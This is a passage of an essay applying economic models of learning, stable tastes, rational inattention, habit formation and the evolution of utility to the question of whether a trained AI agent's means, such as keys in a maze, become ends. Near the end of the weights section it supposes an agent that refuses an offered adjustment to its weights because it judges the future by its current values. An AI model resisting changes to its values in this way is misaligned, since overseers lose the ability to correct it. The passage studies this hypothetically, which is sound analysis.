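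Suppose a warehouse's stock is x units away from the ideal level. The gap costs x² each day, correcting it by a units costs a², and tomorrow's costs count for 0.9 of today's. The manager forecasts that one more unit of gap tomorrow will cost 2p times the size of the gap, so she corrects a fraction 0.9p/(1 + 0.9p) of today's gap. She then works out what today's gap costs, which gives her a new p equal to 1 plus that fraction. She starts with p at 0, so she corrects nothing and her new p is 1. She corrects 47% of the next gap, and p rises to 1.47. After that she corrects 57%, then just under 59%, which is almost exactly the optimal fraction. The manager adopts each new estimate in full, whereas the agents in *Learning to Optimize* revise theirs gradually by regression on past data.

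Evans and McGough prove that such an agent's decisions converge to the optimal ones with probability one, provided that certain conditions hold. They assume quadratic payoffs and a linear law of motion for the state. The agent must know its own payoffs and the effect of its actions on the state, though it can estimate the rest of the law of motion. In addition:

- The payoffs must be concave, so that the agent cannot obtain unlimited gains.
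- The agent must be able to stop the state from running away, and a runaway state must hurt its payoff, so that it has a reason to stop it.
- Under optimal behaviour, the data must neither explode nor move so closely together that a regression cannot separate their effects.
- The agent's estimates must begin near the right values, and a safeguard must keep them from wandering too far off.

The theorem is little help to an agent whose world changes late in life, because the usual procedure gives each new observation less weight as data accumulate. After a thousand periods, the agent may close only about a thousandth of the gap at each step. Evans and McGough mention an alternative, a constant weight, which discounts old data. An agent that learns this way can keep up with change, but its estimates never quite settle.

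### Mistakes that experience does not correct

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience and never correct it. In *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming*, Uhlig and Lettau (1999) study people who choose among rules of thumb by comparing how well each has worked, which is recorded as a single score called the rule's "strength". After using a rule, a person moves its strength part of the way towards the utility she just enjoyed plus the discounted strength of the rule she uses next, as Howitt and Özak explain in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*. This is again much like the update in the maze, except that the stored number belongs to a rule rather than a situation.

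A rule that applies only in good times can displace a better one. Suppose that good and bad years are equally common, and a prudent rule leads to a total of 10 in good years and 4 in bad ones. Its strength will be about 7. A second rule, to spend everything, applies only in good years and leads to a total of 8. In a good year the prudent rule would do better, but the person follows the spending rule because its strength is higher. From then on the person uses the prudent rule only in bad years, so its strength falls towards 4 and the spending rule's lead grows. For simplicity, this example keeps the totals the same when the person changes rules. In Uhlig and Lettau's own example, people can settle on spending all their income in good times even though the optimal rule is available to them. Their working paper, *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (1995), says that bad decisions in good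 times can "feel better" than good decisions in bad times.

This person's utility function never changes, and utility enters every update. The error persists because she averages over different circumstances. Uhlig and Lettau conclude that she could remove the error only by solving the whole problem, which amounts to a full refresh.

Howitt and Özak show that a different way of learning from utility works much better. Their consumer checks whether the last pound she spent in one period brought as much utility as a pound spent in the next, after discounting, and adjusts her spending rule if not. Within 500 periods, more than nine in ten consumers come within half a per cent of the best achievable welfare, measured in consumption. The consumer has to know her own utility function but doesn't need to keep a score for every rule.

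Past errors can also make people with the same tastes behave differently. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025), households do not know how their incomes evolve, so they learn from experience what savings are worth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes simulations in which past unemployment continues to reduce spending, even among households whose current circumstances are the same. All the simulated households start out identical, and they later differ only because their experiences have left different errors in their value functions, not because unemployment has changed their tastes. Economists have found the same pattern in real households. The simulations offer one explanation for it, but they do not rule out that losing a job changes what people want.

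In the model of costly reasoning by Ilut and Valchev, the agent remembered its best guesses at actions. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, have it remember what actions are worth. It keeps an estimate Q(a, s) of the total utility to expect from taking action a in situation s, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Besides thinking, it can now learn by acting and seeing how much utility follows. Experience is informative because, for an agent that goes on to act optimally,

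u(a, s) = Q(a, s) − βE[Q(a′, s′)]

where a′ and s′ are the next action and situation. The utility the agent has just enjoyed therefore tells it how far apart two of its stored values ought to be. The agent experiments more when it is unsure, and it gives more weight to whichever source it finds more reliable. As in the earlier model, confidence can therefore keep an old value in use long after a change.

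### Cutting the link to utility

The stored values in these models can be wrong for decades, or even permanently, but they are still estimates of a quantity that the utility function defines, and every update incorporates some new utility. So storing valuations is not enough to turn a means into an end.

These models assume that an agent knows its utility function, even when they remove much of what it would ordinarily know. The households in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* do not know the form of their income process, yet they can still evaluate the utility of what they spend. Evans and McGough call it "quite natural" that an agent should know its own payoffs, since otherwise it could hardly make informed decisions. That seems reasonable for a human shopper, but for a system that acquires its wants through training, it assumes the point in dispute.

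The household with the deposit shows what can happen without that link. Suppose first that it stops updating its stored value. The value stays at 20, so the household keeps the deposit for ever. This valuation is stale, however long it lasts, because the household still has its utility function and would cash the deposit in if something prompted it to work the problem out again.

Now suppose instead that having the deposit has come to give the household utility of 1.5 a year in itself, as much as the interest it lost. Keeping the deposit is again worth 20, so neither the update nor a full refresh changes the stored value. Any amount above 0.5 a year would make the household keep the deposit permanently. This is an altered goal, like the shop's attachment to its old price.

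The hardest case is a household that has lost its utility function, u, and has only the stored value of 20. It cannot refresh that value, because it has no ends from which to recompute it. One could call the 20 an outdated estimate of the value of spending the household no longer knows it wanted, or say that the household now wants the deposit. The economic models do not settle which description is right, because their agents always keep u. For a learned agent, the answer depends on whether training has left it with anything that functions as u, separate from its stored valuations.

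## Why economists hold utility fixed

The agents in all these models keep the same utility function, whatever else they get wrong. Economists have two good reasons for this, though neither shows that people's wants never change. First, a change of taste can explain any behaviour, which makes it too easy an explanation. Second, economists can rarely infer both what people want and how much attention costs them from choices alone, so they have to hold one fixed to measure the other.

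### Tastes as a last resort

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) makes the clearest methodological case for holding utility fixed. If people in one town smoke more than people in another, an economist who puts this down to taste has nothing more to say and leaves the matter to psychologists. An economist who assumes that tastes are the same in both towns has to keep looking for a difference in prices, incomes or knowledge, and may find one. Stigler and Becker therefore propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They claim that this assumption leads to more useful results, but not that they can prove it. They write that tastes come with "endless degrees of freedom", whereas the rest of economic theory constrains prices and incomes.

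Their advice applies to the maze. If an agent keeps fetching keys after the locks change, an observer can always say that it has come to like keys, and if it stops, that it no longer likes them. An outdated belief is a riskier explanation, because it implies that the agent will stop once it learns that the locks have changed.

Addiction looks like the hardest case for stable tastes, since the taste seems to grow with use. Stigler and Becker answer that people do not want goods for themselves. They want things that they produce from goods, time and skill. A music lover, for example, wants musical appreciation, M, and produces it from listening time t and a stock S of musical experience:

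M = M(t, S)

A listener's past appreciation of music builds up a stock, and the larger the stock, the more appreciation she gets from an hour of listening. Her utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys, never changes. She consumes more music as she gets older because practice has increased the appreciation she gets from each hour.

With heroin, past euphoria runs down the stock and makes each dose less effective. Euphoria, which is what the user wants, becomes more expensive, so the user consumes less of it but may still take more heroin. Suppose that 10 doses at first yield 10 units of euphoria, that each dose later yields half as much, and that the user ignores the future. If doubling the price of euphoria cuts the amount the user wants to 7.1 units, the user needs about 14 doses. If it cuts the amount to 2.5 units, the user needs only 5.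 Heroin use therefore grows only if the demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to its price, whereas time spent listening to music grows only if the demand for appreciation is sensitive to its price.

This implies that a tax should reduce a harmful addiction only a little and a beneficial one a lot. Economists could not predict either effect by assuming only that the taste has grown.

Stigler and Becker treat everyday habits as a way to save on decisions. A shopper looks for the cheapest seller, then goes back to the same one until the bargain has worn off. If a search costs C, the price it finds is p, and that price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is about

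√(2C/(δp))

If a £10 item's price rises by 1% with each purchase and searching costs £5, the shopper would search every tenth purchase. If the price rises by 4% each time, the shopper would search every fifth. The shopper resembles the firms in the sticky-information model, but chooses how often to update.

They explain in a similar way why older people adapt less than the young to permanent changes in the world. Older people have skills suited to earlier conditions and fewer years to profit from new ones. Skills can therefore lag too. A person can know every relevant fact, think the matter through and still lack the skill to act differently, so a full refresh may leave behaviour unchanged even though utility has not changed. In the separating test, an experimenter should therefore make sure the agent can reach the coin easily. Otherwise, an agent that has only practised the left path might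 avoid the right one because of the effort.

### Is a changed skill better than a changed taste?

Critics reply that Stigler and Becker have moved the arbitrariness elsewhere. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, quotes Tyler Cowen's 1989 objection that saying listening changes how much relaxation music produces is not very different from saying it changes the taste for music. Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the modeller can freely choose how much skill people have, how it works and even what they ultimately want. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically irrefutable, and so no better than saying that tastes change arbitrarily.

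*Allocating Time* supports this with a short proof. If one unit of each good produces exactly one unit of a matching commodity, with no time or skill involved, then utility over commodities is just utility over goods, as in the ordinary theory. So the idea that households produce what they want rules out nothing that the ordinary theory allowed. Any new prediction has to come from further assumptions, such as that euphoria makes later doses weaker. The prediction about taxes is a real one, but it does not follow from stable tastes without that assumption.

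Bryan Caplan's *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs* (2003) disputes a common claim among economists that differences in preferences "explain everything and therefore nothing". Caplan argues that this holds only if there is no other evidence about people's preferences, and that personality research provides such evidence. Eric Rasmusen's *Notes on Caplan (2003) on Personality Tests and the Five-Factor Model* summarises some of it. People differ on five broad traits, and these differences are correlated with behaviour. For example, conscientious people do better at their jobs, and criminals tend to score low on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Scores change in people's twenties but not much after thirty, and ratings by spouses and colleagues show the same stability.

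This evidence counts against Stigler and Becker's proposal that tastes are similar across people, and partly supports their proposal that tastes are stable over time, since people's personalities differ but stay fairly constant from age thirty. However, a personality trait is not a utility function. Someone might remain equally conscientious for forty years while coming to care about entirely different things. Caplan's logical point matters more here, because it means that a change of goal can be a respectable explanation for puzzling behaviour if there is independent evidence of the change.

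Frank Knight, who taught at Chicago before Stigler and Becker, disagreed with their view of people. He denied that people start out with fully formed and stable tastes, as the University of Richmond's *Knight on Authority and Leadership* (2020) explains. He called them "restless" and thought they want to become better by their own standards. On this view, a smoker who is trying to quit is trying to become a different sort of person. Yet Knight also accepted that a science needs a stable subject matter. He saw fixed wants as a condition for doing economics, but thought this condition left much of human life outside the field.

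Jacobs describes a related dispute about addicts. If they maximise a stable utility function, it seems they should be content with their addiction, but some check into clinics to escape it. Becker answered that an addict may have taken a reasonable gamble and lost, not knowing how strongly one more dose would hook him. This explains regret, but it works less well for people who know exactly what the next cigarette will do to them and smoke it anyway, wishing they did not want it.

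Stigler and Becker's proposal survives these objections as a rule about where to look first. It gives no reason to believe that wants are fixed, and one of the arguments for it is weaker for learned agents than for people. Becker and Robert Michael had argued in 1973 that no science had a good theory of how preferences form, so appealing to preferences explained nothing. Nobody has a complete theory of how training forms an agent's wants either, but the people who train an agent can record, repeat and vary the process, which no one can do with a person's childhood.

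### One menu reveals very little

Someone who walks past a bargain may not want it or may not have noticed it. Jacobs argues more generally that economists can test whether preferences are stable only if they assume that people choose rationally, and can test rationality only if they assume stable preferences. Rational inattention models allow a more exact version of this argument because they quantify the effort of noticing.

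*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2023) considers an analyst who knows precisely what information costs an agent but nothing about the agent's utility. The agent faces a menu, which is a finite list of actions, and does not know the state of the world. It buys some information and acts, and the analyst sees how often the agent takes each action in each state. Proposition 1 shows that any pattern of choices the agent could achieve at finite cost can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a pattern that is optimal for some utility function. So no finite amount of data can refute the analyst's theory of costs unless the agent makes choices that require information it could not have acquired.

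At the fork in the maze, the agent can go left or right. Suppose keys work half the time, the agent's prior matches that frequency, and each unit of information it acquires reduces its payoff by λ = 0.3. Only chests and coins give it utility, so left is worth 0.6 more than right when keys work and 0.3 less when they don't. Matějka and McKay's logit rule implies that it goes left 95% of the time when keys work and 48% of the time when they don't.

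Now suppose that the analyst sees the opposite, an agent that goes left 48% of the time when keys work and 95% when they are useless. This looks like a blunder, but it is exactly optimal for an agent with the same λ that prefers useless keys. The analyst can find the payoffs by running the logit rule backwards:

Δ(x) = λ[L(x) − L̄]

Here Δ(x) is how much more going left is worth than going right in state x. L(x) is the log-odds of going left in that state, and L̄ is the log-odds of the average probability of going left. The log-odds of a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). For the odd agent, the formula gives −0.3 when keys work and 0.6 when they do not. Any two percentages strictly between 0 and 100 give some pair of payoffs, so the analyst can never say that such a pattern is wrong.

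Lipnowski and Ravid explain the general result geometrically. When plotted, the costs of all possible patterns of choices form a surface curved like a bowl. A utility function corresponds to a tilted plane, and the agent's best pattern is the point where the plane touches the bowl from below. Nearly every point on the bowl has a plane that touches it there, so the analyst can use that plane's slope to find a utility function that makes the agent's choices optimal.

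If the agent goes left 80% of the time in both states, the formula gives zero in each, which means that the agent is indifferent between left and right and could do anything. Theorem 1 shows that excluding indifference adds few predictions. It assumes that more information always costs more, that there are at least as many states as actions, and that the agent has enough freedom in choosing what to learn. Then, arbitrarily close to any feasible pattern, there is another that is the *only* optimal one for some utility function. For example, suppose an agent goes left 80% of the time when keys work and 79% when they do not. This fits payoffs that favour left by 0.009 in the first state and right by 0.009 in the second, and no other pattern does as well with those payoffs.

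Restricting utility lets the theory make predictions again. If the analyst knows that the agent wants only chests and coins, the reversed pattern refutes the theory. Experimenters who study people restrict utility by assuming that it rises in proportion to money, or by paying in chances to win a prize. The obvious counterpart for a trained agent is to assume that it wants reward, but whether it does is part of what the experimenter is trying to find out.

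### Wants, beliefs and attention together

In practice the analyst knows neither the cost nor the utility, and often not the agent's prior beliefs either. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study what choices can reveal about all three. Only differences in payoff matter, since adding the same amount to every option changes no choice. If the analyst knows how much the payoff difference between left and right changes from one state to another, the cost of information follows:

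λ = (change in payoff difference) / (change in log-odds)

In the maze, going left is worth 0.9 more when the keys work than when they are useless. The log-odds of going left rise by 3, from −0.09 to 2.91, so λ is 0.9/3 = 0.3. An analyst who didn't know the payoff difference could learn only the ratio of payoffs to λ.

Even an analyst who knows λ can confuse wants with beliefs. An outdated belief can look like a liking for keys, as with the inattentive agent, and pessimism about whether keys work can hide a liking for them. For example, a second agent with λ = 0.3 believes keys work only 35% of the time but values a key at 0.1 in itself. It makes the same choices as the first.

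Kristensen and Zhu show that we can learn very little from choices if we have no exclusion restrictions and know little about the model's structure. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that something observable affects one of the unknowns but not the others. For example, brighter lights in the maze might make the locks easier to inspect without changing what the agent wants. For a learned agent, further training would be a poor choice for this purpose because it could change beliefs, attention and wants all at once.

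Choices that never vary reveal even less. If an agent never checks the locks, its choices put some limits on its payoffs, but the formula for λ cannot be used because it requires variation.

### Several menus, one utility

The analyst can do much better by watching the same agent choose from several menus. Lipnowski and Ravid give an example with three actions, x, y and z, and three equally likely states. In state 1, with all three actions available, the agent takes x a fifth of the time and y and z two fifths each. With only x and y available, it takes x a third of the time and y two thirds. With either menu, it takes each available action equally often over the three states.

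Suppose that information costs are proportional to mutual information, as in the standard model. In state 1 the agent chooses y twice as often as x from the larger menu, though it chooses the two equally often overall, so y must be worth λ log 2 more than x in that state. From the smaller menu it again chooses y twice as often as x, which gives the same figure. The two figures could have differed, so comparing them is a test, and it requires no information about payoffs. With a third menu, containing only y and z, the complete test has six such equations, and the data satisfy all of them.

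The same data refute other theories of cost. If the cost were the square of mutual information, y's advantage over x in state 1 would have to be 0.061 to fit the data from the larger menu and 0.052 to fit the data from the smaller one, and a single utility function cannot give both.

The test works because, for the smooth cost functions economists normally use, choices from one menu reveal the agent's utility, up to an amount that is the same for every action. That utility then constrains choices from the next menu. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a typical pattern of choices from a full menu determines what the agent will choose from every smaller menu (Theorem 2). Lipnowski and Ravid compare their test to the rule that voltage differences around any closed loop in an electrical circuit must add up to zero.

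All of this requires the agent to have the same utility function for every menu. If utility can change freely between menus, then each menu is a separate problem, and Proposition 1 applies to each. Almost any set of choices will then fit almost any theory of cost. For example, the squared-cost theory still fits if the agent cared 16% more about every difference in payoff when it saw the three-action menu. Stigler and Becker objected to rescuing theories in this way.

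Choices depend only on the ratio of payoffs to λ, so drift in utility can also look like a change in attention. An agent that becomes more decisive during training may want things more strongly than before or may have become better at noticing them.

Limiting drift restores part of the test. If no payoff can move by more than d from one menu to the next, y's advantage over x can move by no more than 2d. The squared-cost theory survives only if y's advantage moves by about 0.008, which requires at least one payoff to move by about 0.004 or more. Independent evidence that payoffs had moved less than that would refute the theory. Lipnowski and Ravid offer a related test for a single menu when the analyst knows only that utility lies within some range. It compares the extra cost of each change in behaviour with the most that the change could be worth.

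The separating test in the maze also relies on constant utility. If learning that keys are useless changed what the agent wanted, the test would show how the agent responds to the lesson, not what it wanted beforehand. This assumption is most plausible if the experimenter stops training the agent before the test. If the agent keeps learning during the test, the assumption needs a separate defence.

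### Putting the past into the utility function

Economists do have models in which tastes appear to change. In models of habit formation, the utility of present consumption, c, depends on a stock S that summarises past consumption:

u(c, S)

Jacobs describes several forms. In one, the stock acts as a minimum, and people enjoy only what they consume beyond it. In another, they care about the ratio of current consumption to the stock. Either way, someone used to a high standard of living gets less utility from a given income than someone who is not.

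Becker and Kevin Murphy used the same idea in their 1988 theory of rational addiction, in which people foresee what their present consumption will do to them. Here is a simple example with invented numbers. A smoker's utility each month is

u(c, S) = −(c − 2 − S/2)² − S

where c is the number of packs she smokes a week. The first term is a craving that grows with past smoking, and the second is the harm that past smoking does. At the end of each month, the stock moves halfway towards her current smoking:

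S′ = (S + c)/2

If she ignores the future, she smokes 2 packs a week in the first month, 2.5 in the second and 2.9 in the third, and ends up at 4. If she foresees the effects and counts each month's utility as worth 0.9 of the month before, she starts at 1.3 packs and ends up at 2.6. The formula for u stays the same throughout, even though her smoking doubles in both cases and a friend might say that she has acquired a taste for it. Economists have kept utility fixed by enlarging its domain from present consumption alone to pairs of present consumption and past stock.

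Whether to call this a change of taste is partly a matter of notation. According to Jacobs, Frans Spinnewyn showed in 1981 that any model in which people foresee their own habits is equivalent to one without habits in the utility function, once prices and initial wealth are adjusted. The smoking example illustrates why. Let z stand for c − S/2, the amount she smokes beyond what her habit requires. The smoker always wants z to be near 2. If she smokes more today, she will need more tomorrow to reach the same z, which in effect raises the price of today's cigarettes. So for this class of models, Cowen was right that a change in taste is much the same as a change in the ability to produce enjoyment.

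The model is still testable because it specifies in advance how S changes. Suppose the short-sighted smoker has settled at 4 packs a week and then spends three months somewhere without cigarettes. Her stock S falls from 4 to 0.5, so the model predicts that she will want 2.25 packs a week when she returns, and it is wrong if she immediately wants 4.

Economists have tested such predictions with mixed results. Jacobs cites studies of household spending in several countries that found strong effects of habit, and others that found none. British data suggested that people foresee their habits, while American data suggested that they do not.

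Yew-Kwang Ng and Jianguo Wang went a step further in 2001 and let people choose their tastes. In their model, a person gets utility

V(x, a) − K(Δa)

from goods x and a taste a, such as how materialistic she is, where K is the cost of changing that taste by Δa. Someone who becomes rich may find it worthwhile to become more materialistic. She makes even this decision by a function that never changes.

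### The weights as the stock

The same device works for a learned agent. What it does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so let S stand for the weights. In the maze, one could write its utility as

u = chests + 0.3 × coins + k(S) × keys

where k(S) is how much an agent with weights S wants a key for its own sake. If training raises k from 0 to 0.4, the agent comes to want keys, but the formula for u stays the same. In this sense every agent has a fixed utility function, whatever training does to it.

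By itself, this formula predicts nothing, because k can be chosen to fit any behaviour. If the agent fetches useless keys on Monday and ignores them on Tuesday, then k was high on Monday and low on Tuesday. The smoker's model could be proved wrong because it specified how S changes and how S affects her wants before anyone looked at her behaviour. A learned agent's training algorithm specifies exactly how its weights change, since it computes each new set from the old set and the training data. But there may be billions of weights, and nobody can write down the function k that turns them into a desire for keys. A useful law would describe k directly, such as how much it rises with every thousand runs in which keys lead to chests, and how fast it falls once they stop doing so. An experimenter could try to fit such a law by measuring the agent's wants at successive stages of training, and the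 law would then make predictions that could turn out to be false.

Letting utility depend on more variables also weakens what "fixed utility" implies. In the sticky-price models, the best price did not depend on a firm's history, but with S in the utility function, the best action does. Two short-sighted smokers who know all the same facts will want 4 packs a week if S is 4 and 2 packs if S is 0, and rethinking will not make their choices match. Similarly, an agent with k at 0.4 gives up the coin for a useless key even after a full refresh. Its goal has changed, even though u, as a function of both outcomes and weights, has not. The results about refreshing rely on the narrower kind of fixed utility, in which the best action does not depend on history.

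The learned agent may also differ from the smoker in how it judges the future. In Becker and Murphy's model, the far-sighted smoker judges each future month by the stock she will have by then. A learned agent might plan that way, or it might judge the whole future by its current weights. Suppose it does not yet value keys, and each run allows it either one useless key or one chest. Someone offers to adjust its weights so that k becomes 2. If it maximises u over outcomes and weights together, it should accept, because it will then get 2 from a key in every run instead of 1 from a chest. If it judges by its current weights, it should refuse, because after the adjustment it would collect keys and leave the chests shut. Both kinds of agent fit the same formula for u and behave identically until someone makes the offer.

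## Evolutionary models in which the means become ends

Economists took the smoker's cravings and the shop's wish for profit as given, but a few have asked where utility functions come from. People enjoy meals and sex for their own sake, and many use contraception to have sex without producing descendants, even though natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. An animal that wanted only descendants, and treated food and sex as means to them, might seem to be the best design.

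These economists argue that means become ends because individuals know too little. If the original objective is to leave descendants, an agent that wants some of the means for their own sake can achieve it better than one that wants only descendants, provided the agent is ignorant in certain ways.

### A liking for the act itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study an agent that makes one decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as eating some food it has found. It then either succeeds, meaning it lives long enough to reproduce, or fails. Its chance of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. These chances vary between situations, and the agent sees only a signal about each. It turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. Let Δ be the true difference p − q, and δ the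 agent's estimate of it.

Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Accepting gives it an extra y, whatever happens next. If y is zero, the agent eats only because it thinks that eating will help it reproduce. If y is positive, it likes eating. It accepts when

y + δ > 0

Ideally, it would accept exactly when Δ is positive. No value of y can guarantee that, because δ is only an estimate, but some values lead to more success than others. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best one satisfies

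E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

An agent with a liking of y is undecided when δ equals −y. The equation requires accepting and rejecting to be equally good, on average, in those undecided cases. If accepting were better there, a slightly larger y would tip those cases into acceptance and raise the agent's success. (The proof assumes that options which look better to the agent are never worse on average.)

So y = 0 is best only if accepting and rejecting are equally good, on average, whenever they look equally good to the agent. This is always true for an agent that reads its signals perfectly, so such an agent should want only success. If the agent misreads its signals, the condition holds only when its errors in the two directions cancel out where the options look equally good, and almost any small change in circumstances would upset that balance.

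One of their examples can be described with an animal that finds food. The animal can judge exactly its chance of success if it eats, p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it goes without is always a third, but it does not know this and in effect guesses a random number between 0 and 1. If it has no liking for food, it eats when p is higher than the guess. When the two are equal, it is undecided, but p averages a half in those cases and going without gives only a third, so the animal is turning down too much food.

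If the agent has a liking of y, it is undecided when p is y below the guess. This can happen only if p lies between 0 and 1 − y, so p averages (1 − y)/2 in these cases. Setting this average equal to a third gives y = 1/3.

| Animal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Guesses q, no liking for food | 50.0% |
| Guesses q, likes food by 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Knows q, no liking for food | 55.6% |

The liking makes up for a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance. If going without gave a chance of a half instead of a third, the same calculation would give y = 0. The animal's guess would be as useless as before, but by coincidence it would need no liking.

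### The cases that y can change

The animal's guesses about going without average a half, when the truth is a third, so it overrates going without by a sixth on average. The best liking, y, is a third, which is twice that error. A y of a sixth would cancel the average error but give the animal a success rate of only 51.9%. The average error is a poor guide to the best y because y can affect a choice only when the animal is already close to undecided.

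The best correction can even push the agent further in the direction of its average error. Suppose an option with an apparent gain of δ has a true gain of 0.1 + 0.5δ on average. An apparent gain of 0.6 then corresponds to a true gain of 0.4, so if most options look that good, the agent is too optimistic overall. Yet the agent turns down an option with an apparent loss of 0.1, which would bring a gain of 0.05. The best y is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which pushes an over-optimistic agent further towards accepting. In another example by Samuelson and Swinkels, the agent's estimates of both p and q are right on average, but it would still do best with a slight dislike of the option, about 0.06.

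If the true gain is a + bδ, the best y is a/b. The number b measures how informative the agent's estimate is. As b approaches zero, the best y grows so large that the estimate hardly matters. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is an example. People can stop themselves from blinking for a few seconds, but they seldom have reliable information that doing so would be a good idea.

An agent may also judge some routes to the same good more accurately than others. A hunter may have a fair idea of the dangers of today's hunt but a poor idea of whether a famine is coming, which would make it worth eating the meat already at hand. In one example, the best push towards accepting food is 3/8 when it is at hand and 1/8 when it takes a hunt. Selection can produce both by giving the agent a liking of 1/8 for food and a loss of 1/4 if it turns down food in front of it. According to Samuelson and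 Swinkels, this is why people put the cashews away before dinner: they would rather not see them than see them and resist. In the maze, an agent with such wants might give up the coin for a key in plain view but never go looking for one, so an experimenter should run the separating test both with a key in view and with one the agent has to find.

### Lessons an individual cannot learn

The agent in that model misjudges its evidence, whereas the one in Rayo and Robson's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) reasons perfectly but lacks some of the evidence. The paper describes natural selection as if it were an employer, called Nature, that designs the individual's utility function. Nature's information, s, consists of facts that stayed the same throughout evolution, such as that fatty food provides energy. The individual's information, t, is local, such as where the prey is today.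 Both bear on a state of the world, σ, that neither Nature nor the individual observes directly. The individual chooses an action, x, which together with σ determines its fitness, y, meaning the number of its offspring, adjusted for their quality. In this model, y no longer stands for a liking.

They compare four scenarios, which differ in what the individual knows and in whether its utility function can respond to local information:

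| | Utility can depend on t | Utility cannot depend on t |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual knows s** | I. Wanting only fitness works, and so does a built-in list of responses | II. Wanting only fitness works |
| **Individual does not know s** | III. A built-in list of the right action for every t works | IV. The individual has to care about actions as well as fitness |

Rayo and Robson think that only the fourth resembles human beings. Nobody is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's health, though people do seem to like the smell of mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own. Nor is anyone born with a list of the right response to every circumstance. For the fourth scenario, they prove that the utility function

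U = y + α(x, s)

leads the individual to the same action that someone who knew both s and t would choose. The term α attaches utility to the action itself. The proof needs several assumptions, including that higher values of s and t make a higher σ more likely, and that a higher σ makes more of every action worthwhile. They also show that fitness alone would fail as a utility function, except by coincidence.

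Here is an example with invented numbers. An animal must decide how much food to store for the winter. The right amount is σ, and its fitness is −(x − σ)², which falls as it misses the right amount by more. The long experience of its species points to 10 units, and what it has seen this autumn points to 4. If the two kinds of evidence are equally precise, the best amount to store is 7. But the animal has only its own evidence, so if it wanted only fitness it would store 4. Rayo and Robson's solution for this case is

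U = −(x − σ)² − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

where s is 10 and λ is the weight that the species' evidence deserves, here a half. The second term makes the animal uncomfortable with any store other than 10, and the compromise between this feeling and its own evidence is to store 7. It need not know why it feels that way. If the species' evidence were three times as precise as its own, the second term would count three times as much and the animal would store 8.5. If its own evidence were perfect, the second term would vanish.

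The strength of a liking therefore depends on what the individual does not know. Rayo and Robson (2013), in a revised *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, contrast this with the common view that people like things in proportion to their contribution to fitness. The 2012 version illustrates the point with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall. Hikers could learn almost nothing that would make approaching a bear a good idea, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave rivers to their judgement. This is an anecdote, and hikers might fear bears more for other reasons.

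In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that likings make up for bad predictions, but deny that likings must therefore be unrelated to usefulness. If animals tend to underrate good options and overrate bad ones, the likings that correct them will favour whatever is useful. Korb and Brumley simulated Samuelson and Swinkels's model with a population of agents spreading over a grid, and found that liking and fitness could be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated, depending on the predictions they gave the agents. The correlations were only around 0.01 in either direction, so the simulation supports the logical point but is little evidence of how closely real likings follow usefulness. Samuelson and Swinkels never claimed that the two were unrelated, and their formula a/b gives a larger liking to options that are worth more, other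 things being equal.

### Too few children to learn from

An individual might instead learn from experience which foods lead to more children. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, objects that nobody has enough children for this to work. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each once and then commits to whichever did better, choosing at random after a tie, settles on B a third of the time. After the trials, such individuals average 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for those born preferring A. The gap is small, but after ten generations those born preferring A would have multiplied twice as much as the learners.

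An individual can learn which choices bring food much faster than it can learn which bring children. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers an individual who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs (a bandit problem). If its utility function reflects the average rate at which each outcome produces offspring, the individual can adapt to whatever payoffs it meets using a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. The link from food to offspring takes many lifetimes to observe, so the utility function supplies it, and the individual learns where to find food.

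People can face a danger often and still not learn about it until it is too late. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, and a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no warning and has a 31% chance of dying within a year. So an inborn fear is more useful for snakes than for mushrooms. It also helps if the fear persists when someone says that a particular swamp is safe, because people who believe that are sometimes wrong. The best design in this model therefore includes what looks like a failure to update.

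Robson compares such likings to the scores that the chess computer Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions. Woodford drew the same comparison for stored valuations, but likings, unlike stored valuations, persist after a refresh. A chess program gives up its queen for a checkmate, whereas a person who knows that a contraceptive prevents pregnancy does not lose interest in sex. Both valuations may have begun as a summary of what usually led to success, but the person values sex as an end in itself.

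### When the agent learns more, or the world changes

The case for valuing a means gets weaker as the agent understands more. Suppose that the hungry animal's guess about q is now exactly right some of the time and random otherwise. The best liking for food then shrinks quickly:

| How often the guess is right | Best liking for food |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.33 |
| Half the time | 0.10 |
| 90% of the time | 0.02 |
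| Always | 0 |

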